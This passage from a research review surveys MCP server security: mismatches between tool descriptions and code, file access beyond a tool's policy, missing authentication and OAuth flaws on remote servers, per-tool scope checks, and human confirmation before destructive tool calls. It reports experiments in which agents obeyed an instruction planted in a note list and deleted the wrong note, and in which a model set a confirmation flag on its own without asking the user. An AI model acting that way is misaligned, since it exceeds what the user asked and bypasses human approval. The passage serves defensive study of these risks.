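MCPDiff examines a whole project, including functions that the server may never offer to a model. In one case, a server for a brokerage had undocumented functions to submit and cancel orders, but an agent could use them only if the server offered them as tools. MCPDiff also ignores features that the documentation describes but the code lacks.

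Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared individual tools with the descriptions that models see. Let F stand for what a tool is for and E for its effects on its surroundings, such as changed files or data sent elsewhere. They count a tool as inconsistent if:

F(claimed) ≠ F(actual), or E(actual) ⊈ E(claimed)

A tool's description has to match the tool's function exactly. It also has to cover every effect the tool has, but it can include effects that never occur.

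Their program, DCIChecker, first finds each tool in the server's source code and extracts its name, argument schema and description, along with the function that runs when a model calls it. It then follows that function's calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep, and collects their code. It leaves out routine library functions but lists calls that matter for security, such as those that contact a website or read a stored secret.

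Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, then compares the collected code with the description. A language model's answer tends to follow the framing of the question, so DCIChecker prompts the model twice, once asking whether the code and description are consistent and once asking whether they are inconsistent. If the two answers agree, including on the kind of mismatch, DCIChecker accepts the verdict. If they differ, DCIChecker gives the model both explanations and has it choose between them.

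Shi and colleagues took their sample of 19,200 tools, on 2,214 servers written in Python, from an earlier collection covering several marketplaces. Of the tools, 2,170 had no description. One likely reason is that the Python SDK can take the description from a comment in the code, so a developer who writes no comment publishes a tool without a description.

DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools as inconsistent, which is 9.9% of all tools and 11.2% of the 17,030 it could compare. It found at least one inconsistent tool on 775 servers, or 35% of the servers. A group of 183 servers accounted for 60% of the cases.

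### The kinds of mismatch

Shi and colleagues distinguish seven kinds of mismatch between what a tool declares and what it does. The examples here use a tool described as "search the minutes for a name", except where the problem is in the description itself.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Undeclared function | It also searches the user's cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | It searches only the latest minutes |
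| Different function | It deletes the minutes |
| Ambiguous description | The description is only "process the minutes" |
| Undeclared use of resources | It first builds an index of the whole disk |
| Undeclared change | It changes who can open the folder |
| Undeclared disclosure | It sends the name to an outside company |

Some of these mismatches matter more than others for a permission policy. Overclaimed functions were the most common, at 35.4% of cases, but a tool that searches fewer files than it declares still stays within its limits. The three kinds of undeclared effect made up 24.8% of cases, which is about 470 tools, or 2.8% of those that DCIChecker could compare. The remaining 40% were undeclared functions, different functions and ambiguous descriptions. The share of tools that do more than they declare is therefore smaller than the headline figure, but it can't be calculated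 exactly from the published totals.

An overclaim is more serious if it concerns a safeguard. One trading tool was described as requiring the user to approve each order, but its code submitted orders without asking. Another was described as converting PDF files locally, but it uploaded them to an outside service. A user who relied on either description would have had no reason to add a safeguard. Shi and colleagues found both cases by reading the code, and they report neither actual harm nor a fix.

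### How accurate is DCIChecker?

Two of the researchers checked the results by hand on 400 randomly selected tools, half of which DCIChecker had judged consistent and half inconsistent. A third researcher settled their disagreements. The reviewers found eight false alarms and five missed mismatches.

On the same tools, the procedure found only 47% of the mismatches when it asked just the question about consistency. When it asked just the question about inconsistency, it found all of them, but 21% of its alarms were false. With both questions, it found 97.5% of the mismatches, and 4% of its alarms were false.

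The 97.5% applies only to this sample, in which half of the tools came from each group. Across the whole study, DCIChecker judged about eight times as many tools consistent as inconsistent. If 2.5% of its "consistent" judgments were wrong, as in the sample, it missed around 380 mismatches and found about 83% of the total. The true share of inconsistent tools would then be about 13% of those compared, instead of 11.2%. This estimate is rough because it depends on only five errors.

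Shi and colleagues also built 280 mismatches of known kinds. DCIChecker found 263 of them and did worst on ambiguous descriptions, where it found 26 of 40. Deciding when a description is too vague takes more judgement than identifying the other kinds of mismatch.

They also ran other programs on the 197 mismatches the reviewers had confirmed. Their own version of MCPDiff found 90, which suggests that MCPDiff's 13% and DCIChecker's 11% do not measure the same thing. Agent Scan, a security scanner for MCP servers, raised an alert on 50. Bandit and Semgrep, two general scanners for insecure code, raised alerts on 34 and 5. These three scanners look for other problems, so a clean result from them is only weak evidence that a tool's description is accurate.

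### Documentation drift or deceit?

Many of these mismatches are probably innocent. A developer may add a feature and forget to update the description, or describe a planned feature and never build it. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) attributes mismatches to the freedom MCP gives developers in writing descriptions. Li, Ma and colleagues point out that a description can mislead an agent without malicious intent.

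The pattern of mismatches supports this explanation. The largest group involved tools that claimed functions they didn't have, whereas a dishonest developer has more reason to hide what a tool does than to promise a missing feature. On servers with several inconsistent tools, two thirds of the mismatches were of the server's most common type. Shi and colleagues suggest that developers repeat habits and reuse templates across their tools.

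Some evidence also suggests that developers rarely update descriptions. Afsar cites a study by Bharti that followed 19,099 servers in the registry for 89 days and found that only 8.6% had their descriptions rewritten. Unchanged descriptions would drift from the code if the code changed during that time, but the figure doesn't show whether it did. The figure also covers the servers' registry entries, while DCIChecker compares the descriptions of individual tools.

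None of these studies measured intent, and source code rarely reveals it. A deceptive developer could make a hidden function look like an oversight. The evidence shows at most that drift could account for many of the cases.

The remedy depends on the cause of the mismatch, even though the cause makes no difference to a user whose PDF has gone to an outside company. An honest developer can use a program such as DCIChecker to compare descriptions with code before each release, then correct the descriptions. A dishonest developer won't correct them, so the user needs a limit that doesn't depend on the description, such as a sandbox.

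### Testing file access with an inferred policy

A tool description such as "Read a file" can be accurate without specifying which files the tool may access. A host that approves a call does not normally restrict which of the user's files a local server can open, so an attacker who influences the call's arguments through prompt injection might get an ordinary tool to return a private key.

In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) define a flaw called filesystem capability laundering. For a tool t, Reach(t) is all the file access an attacker could obtain by influencing the tool's arguments, and B(t) is the access that the tool's declaration and the user's setup justify. The tool has the flaw if Reach(t) ⊈ B(t), meaning that at least one reachable file lies outside the justified access.

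Developers seldom write B(t) down, so the researchers' program, MCP-FSD, infers it. A language model drafts a policy from the server's launch settings, the tool's description and any arguments that hold file paths. MCP-FSD then adds the files that the server needs to run. The resulting policy has one list of places where the tool may read and write, and another of places where it may only read.

MCP-FSD puts a fake credential outside this policy and a harmless file inside it. It then makes three runs:

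1. Without a sandbox, it requests the fake credential. If the server returns it, the server's own checks have failed to protect it.
2. With a sandbox that enforces the inferred policy, it requests the harmless file. This has to succeed, which guards against a sandbox so strict that the tool can't work.
3. With the same sandbox, it repeats the request for the fake credential. This time the credential must not come back.

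Like Liu's scripted violations, these requests don't depend on whether a model falls for an attack.

The number of servers fell sharply before this stage:

| Stage | Servers |
|---|---|
| Listed in nine registries | 21,097 |
| Local, open-source and available to test | 7,222 |
| Started and classified | 4,806 |
| Analysed by reading the code | 4,292 |
| Flagged for a possible flaw | 2,818 |

From the flagged servers, MCP-FSD selected candidates that looked likely to return a file's contents. It confirmed 150 cases, each a tool paired with its inferred policy. In 136 of them, the server returned the exact text of the fake credential. MCP-FSD confirmed the other 14 through different evidence, such as a file the tool wrote.

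These 150 cases can't be used to estimate how common such cases are among MCP servers, because the researchers chose candidates that looked vulnerable and one server can account for several cases. They also report that 787 of the 4,806 classified servers (16.4%) could use files although their main purpose was unrelated to files. Many programs have good reasons to save data, so the researchers use this result only to find servers worth examining.

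The public cases include two flaws in Anthropic's Git server, which lets an agent manage a project's version history. The tool for adding files was meant to work within the project's folder, but it also accepted files from outside. In the test, a later response included the contents of the fake credential. Version 2026.1.14 fixed this. Another tool could create a new project anywhere the user's account could write, including in a folder of private keys. The researchers established this flaw by reading the code, and version 2025.9.25 removed the tool. Other findings they reported still lacked fixes or public identifiers at the study's cutoff.

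### Why an inferred policy is weaker evidence

Huang and colleagues measured the accuracy of two classifiers that MCP-FSD uses when it reads code. The first detects tools that can reach files beyond their declared purpose. On 300 tools that the researchers had labelled by hand, it raised one false alarm and missed six flawed tools (99.5% precision, 97.1% recall). The second detects file checks that a caller could bypass. On 297 findings, it raised seven false alarms and missed one flaw (95.3% precision, 99.3% recall).

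The MCP-FSD study did not measure how often the inferred policies are right, which is one of its stated limitations. The three runs can't show whether a policy is right, because the same policy determines both where the fake credential goes and what the sandbox blocks. Suppose the user wants a tool to read every document on the computer, but MCP-FSD infers that it may read only the minutes folder. The server would return a file from another folder, the sandbox would block it, and a request for the minutes would succeed. MCP-FSD would then confirm a violation although the tool had done what the user wanted.

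An inferred policy can also be too broad. In that case MCP-FSD might never test a file that the tool should not be able to reach.

A limit the developer wrote avoids much of this uncertainty. If a server's settings name one folder and its code tries to keep requests inside it, a request that gets out breaks the developer's own rule. Huang and colleagues also treat documented workspace folders as strong evidence. A fixed storage folder in the code is weaker evidence because it may only be the default place to save files. A tool's name is weaker still, since a tool for reading build logs might legitimately need to read a log in any folder.

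In 38 of the 150 confirmed cases, the request got past a check in the code. These are the clearest failures of enforcement. The other 112 may be just as dangerous, but the evidence that they are failures depends on how well the settings and documentation support the inferred limit. Of the 13 findings the researchers selected for disclosure, the evidence for 11 is code or configuration, and the other two rely on the limit that the tool's declaration implies.

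The researchers propose that each tool should state its file access in a machine-readable field, which the user could inspect and the host could enforce. A tester could then use the declared policy instead of guessing at one.

### What reading the code and running the server each miss

DCIChecker only reads code, while MCP-FSD also runs it. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) tried both approaches on the same servers. Their program, mcp-sec-audit, can search code and tool descriptions for patterns linked to risky abilities, such as running commands or writing files. It can also run a server in an isolated container, send it test requests and record the files, programs and network connections it uses.

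On nine deliberately vulnerable servers, searching the code flagged two and running the servers flagged all nine. The difference comes from the programming languages. The code search supports only Python, and it flagged both of the Python servers and none of the seven written in JavaScript. The result shows that testing a running server works whatever language the server is written in, but it doesn't show that reading code is a weak method in general.

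The test that ran the servers got a perfect score, but it also lacked a control, since all nine servers had known flaws. Five of the JavaScript servers received the same risk score even though their flaws ranged from hidden instructions to outdated packages, so the score may partly reflect what any such server does when it runs in the container. Including harmless servers would have shown how many false alarms the method raises.

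False alarms are a wider problem. Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, found that existing security scanners labelled 96.89% of MCP servers as risky, so their warnings give users little help in choosing one. When the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. The scanners also often disagreed with each other.

Reading code can miss a risky action if the developer has disguised it or it happens inside a library. DCIChecker, for instance, follows calls only within the server's own project. The published code may also differ from the program in use. *Exposed by Design* (2026), an audit of 414 live servers, points out that an operator may run another version, add a layer of software around the server or change its settings. Any of these could add or remove restrictions.

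Running a server avoids some of these problems, but the server has to start, and fewer than half of those in Afsar's sample did. In the MCP-FSD study, 86% of Python servers started, compared with 24% of those written in Go and 12% in Rust, so the results mostly describe Python and JavaScript. Chen and colleagues used AI agents to repair servers that wouldn't start and got more than 37,000 of 64,611 running. This gives researchers many more servers to test, but a repaired server may behave differently from the developer's version.

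Even if a server starts, a test may reveal little about it without calling the right tools. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) describes a test that plants recognisable data in a server's files, settings and inputs, then looks for it in the output that a model would see. Simple calls had already succeeded on 35 projects. More targeted calls ran on 33 of these and found 60 cases of planted data reaching the output, in 12 projects. These cases show where the data went, but without a policy they don't show that a tool broke a rule.

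A test also detects only the effects it checks for. MCP-FSD mainly checks whether a server returns a file's contents, so it could miss a tool that deletes the file and returns a confirmation message. To catch this, a tester has to compare the files before and after the call. Huang, Tang and colleagues did so in a separate case study and detected a write outside a server's storage folder. MCP-FSD also doesn't search for harmful combinations of tools, such as one that saves text in a file and another that later acts on that text.

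The two methods work best together, as in Sun and colleagues' study of the SDKs. The tester reads the code to find where to look, then runs it to confirm what happens. But half of the registry's servers now run only on their operators' machines, so an outside tester can't sandbox these servers or inspect their files, and often can't be sure which code they run. The tester can send requests, which may also show whether a server authenticates its callers, but can't observe a change that leaves no trace in the responses.

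## Do remote MCP servers check tokens and scopes?

An outside tester can send requests to a remote server to check three protections that published figures often combine. Authentication means the server refuses callers without credentials. Token validation means it refuses a token that has expired or belongs to another service. Scope enforcement means it refuses a valid token whose scopes don't cover the requested tool.

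Suppose the club from the earlier example keeps its minutes on a remote server that has one scope for reading files and another for changing them. A member's token includes only the reading scope.

| Protection | Request the server should refuse | Force in the July 2026 specification |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Reading the minutes without a token | Optional |
| Token validation | Reading the minutes with an expired token, or one for another server | MUST, if the server supports MCP authorization |
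| Scope enforcement for each tool | Deleting the minutes with the member's token | No rule that tools need separate scopes |

### The authorization exchange, step by step

In OAuth, an authorization server asks the user for consent and issues a token, which the MCP server then accepts or refuses. One organisation may run both. Under the July 2026 specification from Model Context Protocol, the exchange with the minutes server goes as follows:

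1. **Announcement.** The client sends a request without a token, and the server answers with the HTTP status code 401, which tells the client to authenticate. The server MUST publish a document that leads the client to the authorization server. It SHOULD also name the scopes that the request needs, in this case the one for reading.
2. **Choice of scopes.** The client SHOULD ask for the scopes in that reply. If the reply names none, it SHOULD ask for every scope in the server's published list. That list should contain only what basic use requires, so a server that lists everything it offers will lead clients to ask for too much.
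3. **Consent.** The client opens a browser, where the user approves the request. The authorization server sends a short-lived code to the client's return address, and the client exchanges the code for a token. The client MUST state which MCP server the token is for.
4. **Use.** The client MUST send the token with every request. The server MUST check that the token is valid and that it is the intended recipient, and MUST answer an invalid or expired token with a 401.
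5. **Refusal.** The member asks the agent to delete the March minutes. The server SHOULD answer with the status code 403, an error for insufficient scope, and all the scopes that the deletion needs.
6. **Step-up.** The client SHOULD ask the user to approve a new token that combines the scopes it requested earlier with the missing ones. It then retries the request, and gives up after a few attempts. A client that acts on its own behalf, without a user, MAY give up at once.

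These rules specify how a server refuses a call for lack of scope, but not which calls need which scope. The specification separately requires suitable access controls on tools, but a server can meet that requirement without scopes.

### How many servers ask for credentials?

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of remote MCP servers. The researchers found 28,715 possible servers through two search engines that index machines on the internet. They sent each one an opening MCP message, and 7,973 answered as live MCP servers. Of these, 40.55% required no credentials to use their tools, 29.00% required a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth.

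An open server isn't necessarily a failure, since its operator may want to serve everyone. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined in a random sample appeared to be tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, but the server required no credentials. Anyone who could connect could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The researchers reported the problem and obtained a CVE identifier, a public reference number for a vulnerability. They don't say whether the company has fixed it.

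*Exposed by Design* reports a much higher figure, with 380 of 414 audited servers (91.8%) lacking OAuth. The paper's discussion calls these servers unauthenticated, but some required a fixed token or a key. A separate count from the paper's scan of 21 July 2026 found that 106 of 464 servers (23%) exposed tools without requiring any credentials.

The 91.8% is also higher because the study left out servers that answered the opening message with an authentication error, and those servers are the most likely to use OAuth. In Zhou and colleagues' sample, 69.55% of servers lacked OAuth. Even that figure may be too high, because their scan kept only servers that returned a well-formed MCP reply, and a server can reject an unauthenticated client before sending one.

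The population also changes quickly. Of the 464 servers in the 21 July scan, 193 had disappeared three days later, probably because many were short-lived experiments. One researcher did the work, including the manual review of the findings.

Because the servers belonged to other people, the researcher ran no tests designed to overload them, limited simultaneous connections, used no credentials and kept no user data. The study reports 68 vulnerabilities. The researcher disclosed each one to the maintainers and gave them 90 days to respond before publication. When the study appeared, 19 were public and 49 were still confidential.

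The study counts 687 tools that offered to run system commands without requiring credentials. It identified them from their names, descriptions and argument schemas, and sent no commands beyond harmless probes. The count therefore describes what the tools advertised, not what an attacker could have done with each.

### Can an attacker obtain someone else's token?

Requiring a token protects a server only if attackers can't easily get one. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 119 servers. Of the 2,428 that used OAuth, they kept the 1,118 that advertised dynamic client registration, which lets a program sign itself up with the authorization server without manual approval. They then removed duplicates, servers they couldn't sign in to, and 316 servers behind strict company access controls.

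The researchers signed in through Copilot in the VS Code editor, recorded the messages and examined three phases: the client's registration, the user's authorization, and the exchange of the code for a token. On 81 servers there was a fourth phase, delegated authorization, in which the server itself signs in to another service, such as Notion, on the user's behalf. Their program looked for nine kinds of flaw, and they confirmed each reported case by hand.

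| Class of flaw | Flaw | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Client registration (115 servers) | A stranger can register a client with any return address | 114 |
| | The authorization server accepts a client that never registered | 12 |
| Clients on users' own machines (102 servers) | Sign-in works without PKCE, which ties a code to the client that requested it, or with a weak form of it | 81 |
| | The consent page doesn't show where the code will go | 72 |
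| Delegated authorization (18 servers) | The second sign-in lacks PKCE although the first requires it | 12 |
| | The server accepts an altered return address inside the second sign-in | 7 |
| Common OAuth mistakes (34 servers) | The authorization server accepts a return address other than the registered one | 28 |
| | A code works more than once | 6 |
| | The value that links a sign-in request to its reply is missing or predictable | 3 |

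Every server had at least one flaw. The study gives a total of 325 flaws, but its counts for the nine kinds of flaw add up to 335.

The registration result is weak evidence about other OAuth servers, because the researchers selected all 119 servers for offering dynamic registration. The 1,310 OAuth servers that didn't advertise it can't have the most common flaw in the same form.

Not every flaw this study reports breaks a rule. Zhou and colleagues want MCP to change its restrictions on return addresses and its enforcement of PKCE from SHOULD to MUST, so by their own reading many of these servers ignored a recommendation. The July 2026 specification has since deprecated dynamic registration and keeps it only for compatibility with older authorization servers.

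The flaws matter most in combination. One server let agents create, edit and delete documents in a user's workspace. It should have sent the authorization code only to the user's client, but it accepted a different return address and didn't require PKCE. An attacker who tricked a user into approving a sign-in could therefore have obtained a token for the workspace. The researchers used their own accounts and did not take over anyone else's. Their reports led to nine CVE identifiers, seven of them for open registration. Several vendors confirmed the problems, but the study doesn't report which problems they fixed.

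### Does the server validate the token it receives?

There is less evidence on this question because all nine flaws arise before the client uses its token. The study doesn't test whether an MCP server refuses an expired token or one issued for a different MCP server. *Exposed by Design* reports that the fixed tokens in its vulnerability reports were often predictable or even empty.

The MCP specification has required servers to check a token's intended recipient since June 2025, but the official TypeScript SDK leaves this check to the developer. According to Releasebot's *MCP TypeScript SDK Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the SDK gained an option for the check in October 2026, but it is off by default. Unless the developer turns it on, a server built on the SDK makes the check only if the developer's own code does.

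A server can also refuse a bad token in the wrong way. Model Context Protocol's *Upgrading from v1.x to v2*, a guide to the same SDK, warns that token-checking code written for version 1 can make a version 2 server answer an invalid token with a general server error instead of a 401. The server still blocks the call, so a test that checks only for unauthorized access would miss the problem, but the error doesn't tell the client that it needs a new token.

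Upgrading the SDK is not enough to meet the new authorization rules either. Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* describes the rules as opt-ins and lists what developers must enable or implement.

### Who decides which scopes a tool needs?

The developer of a remote MCP server decides whether it checks tokens and scopes. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Scopes Working Group Meeting* (2026) notes that there is no guidance on how to define and manage scopes for tools, which leaves implementations "entirely reliant on the end developers".

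The working group also describes a problem that arises because servers increasingly start replying to a tool call before the tool has run. The status code goes out at the start of the reply, so the server can no longer send a 403 if the tool turns out to need another scope partway through. The server has to work out the required scopes beforehand, even though they may depend on the call's arguments.

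GitHub's MCP server has its own implementation of the scope check. *feat(server): OAuth scope challenge support (step-up auth)* (SamMorrowDrums, 2026) proposes adding the check to the TypeScript SDK so that other developers don't have to write their own. A developer would list the required scopes for each tool, and the SDK would compare them with the token's scopes before the tool ran.

If a developer listed two required scopes, the first version of the proposal wrongly accepted a token with either one. A reviewer noticed this, and the revised version requires both. SamMorrowDrums points out that a harder case remains. When a tool needs two scopes and a broader scope can stand in for one of them, the SDK might accept a token that lacks the other. The proposal was still open in late May 2026 and covered only tool calls, while a separate proposal covered resources and prompts.

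### A step-up that never finished

A server that enforces its scopes correctly still depends on the client to request the missing ones. Soormally's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a test of this by the software company WunderGraph, which used its own MCP server and the official example client from the TypeScript SDK.

The server had one tool that listed employees and another that updated an employee's mood, each with its own scope. The client connected with the reading scope and listed the employees. When it tried to update a mood, the server refused and named the writing scope, as intended. The client then requested a token with only the writing scope, which replaced the old token, so the next read failed. The client switched back to the reading scope, and the browser kept opening to ask for consent.

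The server never allowed a forbidden call. The failure was that a user willing to approve both scopes could never hold them at the same time.

The specification partly supported both programs' behavior. An earlier version advised servers to repeat the scopes the client already had, which would have prevented the loop. But under the OAuth standard that MCP relies on, the server names only the scopes the requested resource needs, and WunderGraph's server did this. Model Context Protocol (2025) also told clients to treat the scopes in a refusal as authoritative for the current request. A developer could read this to mean that those scopes are necessary or that the client should request exactly those scopes.

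The July 2026 specification resolves the conflict by making the client responsible for combining the scopes. Version 2 of the TypeScript SDK does so by default and retries only once unless the developer sets a different limit. The upgrade guide describes this as a change from version 1, so version 1 may lack the fix. WunderGraph reports in *Per-Tool OAuth Scopes for MCP, Derived from Your Schema* that it contributed to the changes in both the SDK and the specification.

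As of April 2026, most MCP clients, including Claude Code, did not support step-up, according to WunderGraph's *Scope Enforcement*. In February, a user of the code editor Cursor reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026) that the only way to approve another scope was to log out and start again.

One workaround WunderGraph suggests is to request every scope when the client first connects. This keeps the tools working, but it also gives write permission to an agent that only needs to read.

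### How much evidence is there on scopes for each tool?

No published study appears to estimate how many remote servers refuse a valid token that lacks the scope for a particular tool. None of the nine flaws that Zhou and colleagues describe concerns this check. The program behind *Exposed by Design* includes a module for auditing scopes, but the published results have no entry for access control. The researcher also used no credentials, and testing scope checks requires a valid token that lacks a required scope. The official conformance suite had no tests of server-side authorization in June 2026.

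Most of the direct evidence comes from developers describing their own software. WunderGraph's test covers one server and one client, and SamMorrowDrums wrote 17 tests for the code in the proposal. Zhou and colleagues also cite a study on a related problem, which found that MCP servers commonly reuse a stored authorization for later tool calls, whoever makes them. On such a server, a caller might be able to use permissions that someone else obtained.

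Measuring enforcement across many servers would be laborious. A tester would need an account on each one and tokens with different scopes, and any call that a server wrongly allowed might change real data. The tester would also need a way to determine which calls each server should refuse, which the official conformance suite lacks too. WunderGraph's server provides this through a tool that returns the scopes for each operation, so a tester could compare the server's refusals with the scopes it declares.

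## Is a person asked before a destructive tool runs?

A token with the right scope allows an agent to delete files, but doesn't show that the user wants a particular file deleted. The model may have misread the task or followed a planted instruction. Asking the user first would catch either mistake. MCP lets the host or the server ask, but requires neither to.

### What the specification asks of each side

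Under the July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification, a person SHOULD always be able to deny tool calls. Hosts SHOULD ask for confirmation before sensitive operations and show the user a call's inputs before sending it. The specification doesn't prescribe how hosts do this.

A host could use tool annotations to decide when to ask the user, but it MUST treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Each host decides which servers to trust. In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol maintainers wrote that most hosts trust any server the user has installed.

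The server can reach the user through elicitation, which means asking a question through the host. When Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the July revision, its example of such a question was "Delete 3 files?" Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) describes the exchange. For the minutes server, it would go as follows:

1. The client sends the request to delete the March minutes. As in every request, it also declares whether the host supports elicitation.
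2. The server leaves the file alone and replies with a question for the user.
3. The host shows the question and the name of the server that sent it. The user accepts, declines or closes the dialog.
4. The client repeats the original request with the user's answer attached, and the server acts on it.

A server MUST NOT send a question to a host that hasn't declared support for elicitation. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) says that servers MUST handle refusals and hosts that fail to process the question, but it doesn't say whether a server that can't ask should go ahead. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) says that a server MUST return a particular error if a request requires a feature the client hasn't declared, but the server's developer decides whether a deletion requires confirmation. A server can therefore refuse to delete without an answer or delete anyway, and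 either choice can comply with the specification.

A host sends the same request whether or not its user has approved the call, so the server can't detect whether approval was given. The host also can't determine whether the server will ask for approval, because a tool's listing has no field for this.

As a result, the server and the host can each rely on the other to ask the user. Yao and colleagues cite a server for the mapping program QGIS that skips its own confirmation by default because its developers expect hosts to check destructive calls. They also describe a database server with a tool that deletes a whole database. If the host supports elicitation, the tool asks the user first; otherwise it goes ahead. Cline, a coding assistant, and LibreChat, a chat application, neither pass on such questions nor ask their own by default, so with either host the tool would delete the database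 without anyone asking the user.

### Few servers ask

Yao and colleagues studied both sides in November 2026 to find out how common this is. For the servers, they read the code in 1,000 repositories from the official MCP registry but did not run it. They chose the 200 repositories with the most stars and drew the other 800 at random. They counted a tool as destructive if calling it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

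They sorted the destructive tools into five tiers by what the server does under its default settings:

| Tier | Confirmation by the server | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | None, and no destructive label | 70% |
| T1 | None, but the tool has a destructive label | 20% |
| T2 | The model can supply the confirmation itself | 8.9% |
| T3 | The server asks the user if the host can pass on the question, and otherwise runs the tool | 0.2% |
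| T4 | The server refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

The study's main estimate for servers, based on the top two tiers, is that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval 82–95%).

A typical T2 tool refuses to delete anything unless the call includes a confirmation flag, which is an argument the model can fill in itself. In 135 of 160 runs where a user had asked for a deletion, one model set the flag on its first call, before the server had requested it and without checking with the user. The flag may make a model less likely to delete something by accident, but it doesn't ensure that a person is asked first.

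Two language models assigned the tiers independently, and a third settled their disagreements. Two people then labelled 60 of the tools without seeing these results, and they agreed on the tier for 58. They felt able to judge whether 56 of the tools were destructive, and disagreed with the models on five of those. In all five, the models had counted a harmless or reversible action, such as renaming a project, as destructive.

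The 90% estimate depends heavily on 40 repositories that the researchers examined in full. The program that searched the 1,000 repositories for destructive tools had flagged only 54 of the 319 in those 40. Almost all the missed tools had no confirmation, and none was in T3 or T4, so including them raised the estimate considerably. Among the flagged tools alone, 28% were in T2 and roughly 70% had no confirmation. The 90% figure is fairly stable, since leaving out any one of the 40 repositories gives a result between 87% and 91%. The split between T0 and T1 is much less certain.

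Only 36 of the 1,000 repositories mentioned elicitation. In 19 of them, at least one tool used it by default before a destructive action, for a total of 168 such tools. If the host couldn't pass the question to the user, 100 of these tools accepted a flag from the model instead, 30 went ahead with the action and 38 blocked it.

### Most hosts don't ask either

Yao and colleagues also examined 41 popular open-source hosts, made up of 25 applications and 16 SDKs for building agents. These agent SDKs provide the software around a model and are separate from the official MCP SDKs. An AI coding agent traced how each host handles an ordinary MCP tool call by default. A second agent repeated the trace for 20 of the hosts and got the same result each time.

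| Default for an ordinary MCP tool call | Applications | Agent SDKs |
|---|---|---|
| The host asks the user | 7 | 0 |
| Annotations determine whether the host asks | 1 | 0 |
| A language model decides | 1 | 0 |
| No approval step | 16 | 16 |

The hosts that ask first include the code editors VS Code and Zed and Google's terminal agent, Gemini CLI. Those without an approval step include Cline, LibreChat and the workflow platforms n8n and Dify. Some of the 32 hosts have narrower checks. The chat application LobeHub, for example, asks about certain shell commands and credential files but not about an ordinary deletion through a server the user has added.

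OpenAI's Codex is the only host that uses annotations to decide whether to ask before a destructive tool runs. It asks unless the server has labelled the tool as non-destructive and either read-only or limited to a closed system. In Qwen Code, a coding agent derived from Gemini CLI, a language model decides. In the other 39 hosts, a destructive label makes no difference, because they either ask anyway or never ask. A read-only label has slightly more influence, since VS Code skips the prompt for tools that have one.

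In their March post, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers called confirmation prompts the most common use of annotations. They also described adoption as uneven, partly because users want different things. Developers of autonomous agents find confirmations a nuisance and rely on sandboxes, while companies want more labels than MCP has. The MCP annotation group still lists how annotations should relate to human approval as an open question.

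A host without an approval step could still pass a server's question on to the user, but only 6 of the 32 such hosts do so by default. Another 6 do so if the application's developer adds code to handle the question.

### Do running programs behave as the code suggests?

Yao and colleagues also ran seven of the hosts to check their reading of the source code. They built a small server with three versions of a tool that deletes a note from a list in memory. One version had only a destructive label, one deleted the note only after the user answered, and one required a confirmation flag.

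The coding agent opencode and four SDKs deleted the note without asking when the tool had only a label. When the tool had a flag, the model supplied the flag. The coding agents Codex and Crush showed an approval dialog, and cancelling it prevented the call. In headless mode, Codex refused all three versions of the tool.

The runs contradicted the source reading only once, for opencode. The code the researchers read supported elicitation, but the release they ran did not yet include it. The agreement elsewhere makes the table more credible, although the runs covered only five of the 32 hosts without an approval step, and none of the large chat applications or workflow platforms among those 32.

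The researchers then tested whether a planted instruction could cause a deletion. The user asked the agent to list the notes and delete one, and the list contained an instruction to delete another. They ran this test 1,200 times, using five low-cost models, four SDKs, and server versions with only a label or with a flag. The agents deleted the second note in 479 runs. One model never deleted it, and the other four each did so in between 10 and 215 of their 240 runs.

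These totals reflect the models' behavior more than the SDKs'. When the tool had only a label, all 180 attempts to delete the second note succeeded, so the outcome depended entirely on whether the model tried. Larger models might try less often, but by default these SDKs would not stop their attempts either.

### Pairing tools with hosts

Whether the user gets a question depends on the combination of tool and host. These are the main possibilities for a destructive tool:

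| Server's behaviour | Host asks the user | Host only passes on questions | Host does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | Host asks | Tool runs | Tool runs |
| Asks if it can, otherwise runs or accepts a flag | Host asks | Server asks | Tool runs |
| Asks if it can, otherwise refuses | Host asks, but the server may still refuse | Server asks | Server refuses |

Yao and colleagues paired each of 269 destructive tools from their sample with each host and worked out whether a person would have to approve the call. They gave more weight to tools that represented a larger part of the registry. No one had to approve the call in 60.7% of pairs with the 25 applications, or in 74.9% of pairs with all 41 hosts.

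Sixteen of the 25 host applications (64%) have no approval step. Servers that prompt for approval or block the call themselves lower the unapproved share by only about three percentage points, so the hosts account for nearly all of it.

The result therefore depends on which applications the researchers chose. When they added seven closed-source products, including Claude Code and Cursor, for which they had to rely on documentation, the share for applications fell from 60.7% to 47.5%. The figures also give every host equal weight, however many users it has, and don't account for how often each tool is called. They describe the software's default configuration, not the share of real deletions that happen without approval.

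### What would change the result?

Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if every host or every server adopted a different default. For the 25 applications, they report these shares of pairs:

| Default | Destructive tool runs without approval | Server refuses because it can't ask | User gets a question about a non-destructive tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current defaults | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
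| Every host passes on servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless the server has labelled the tool safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses without an answer | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Better support for elicitation would change little because few servers use it. If every host asked a person before running any tool not labeled read-only or non-destructive, the unapproved share would fall to 5.4%. This rule follows the specification's worst-case default for missing labels.

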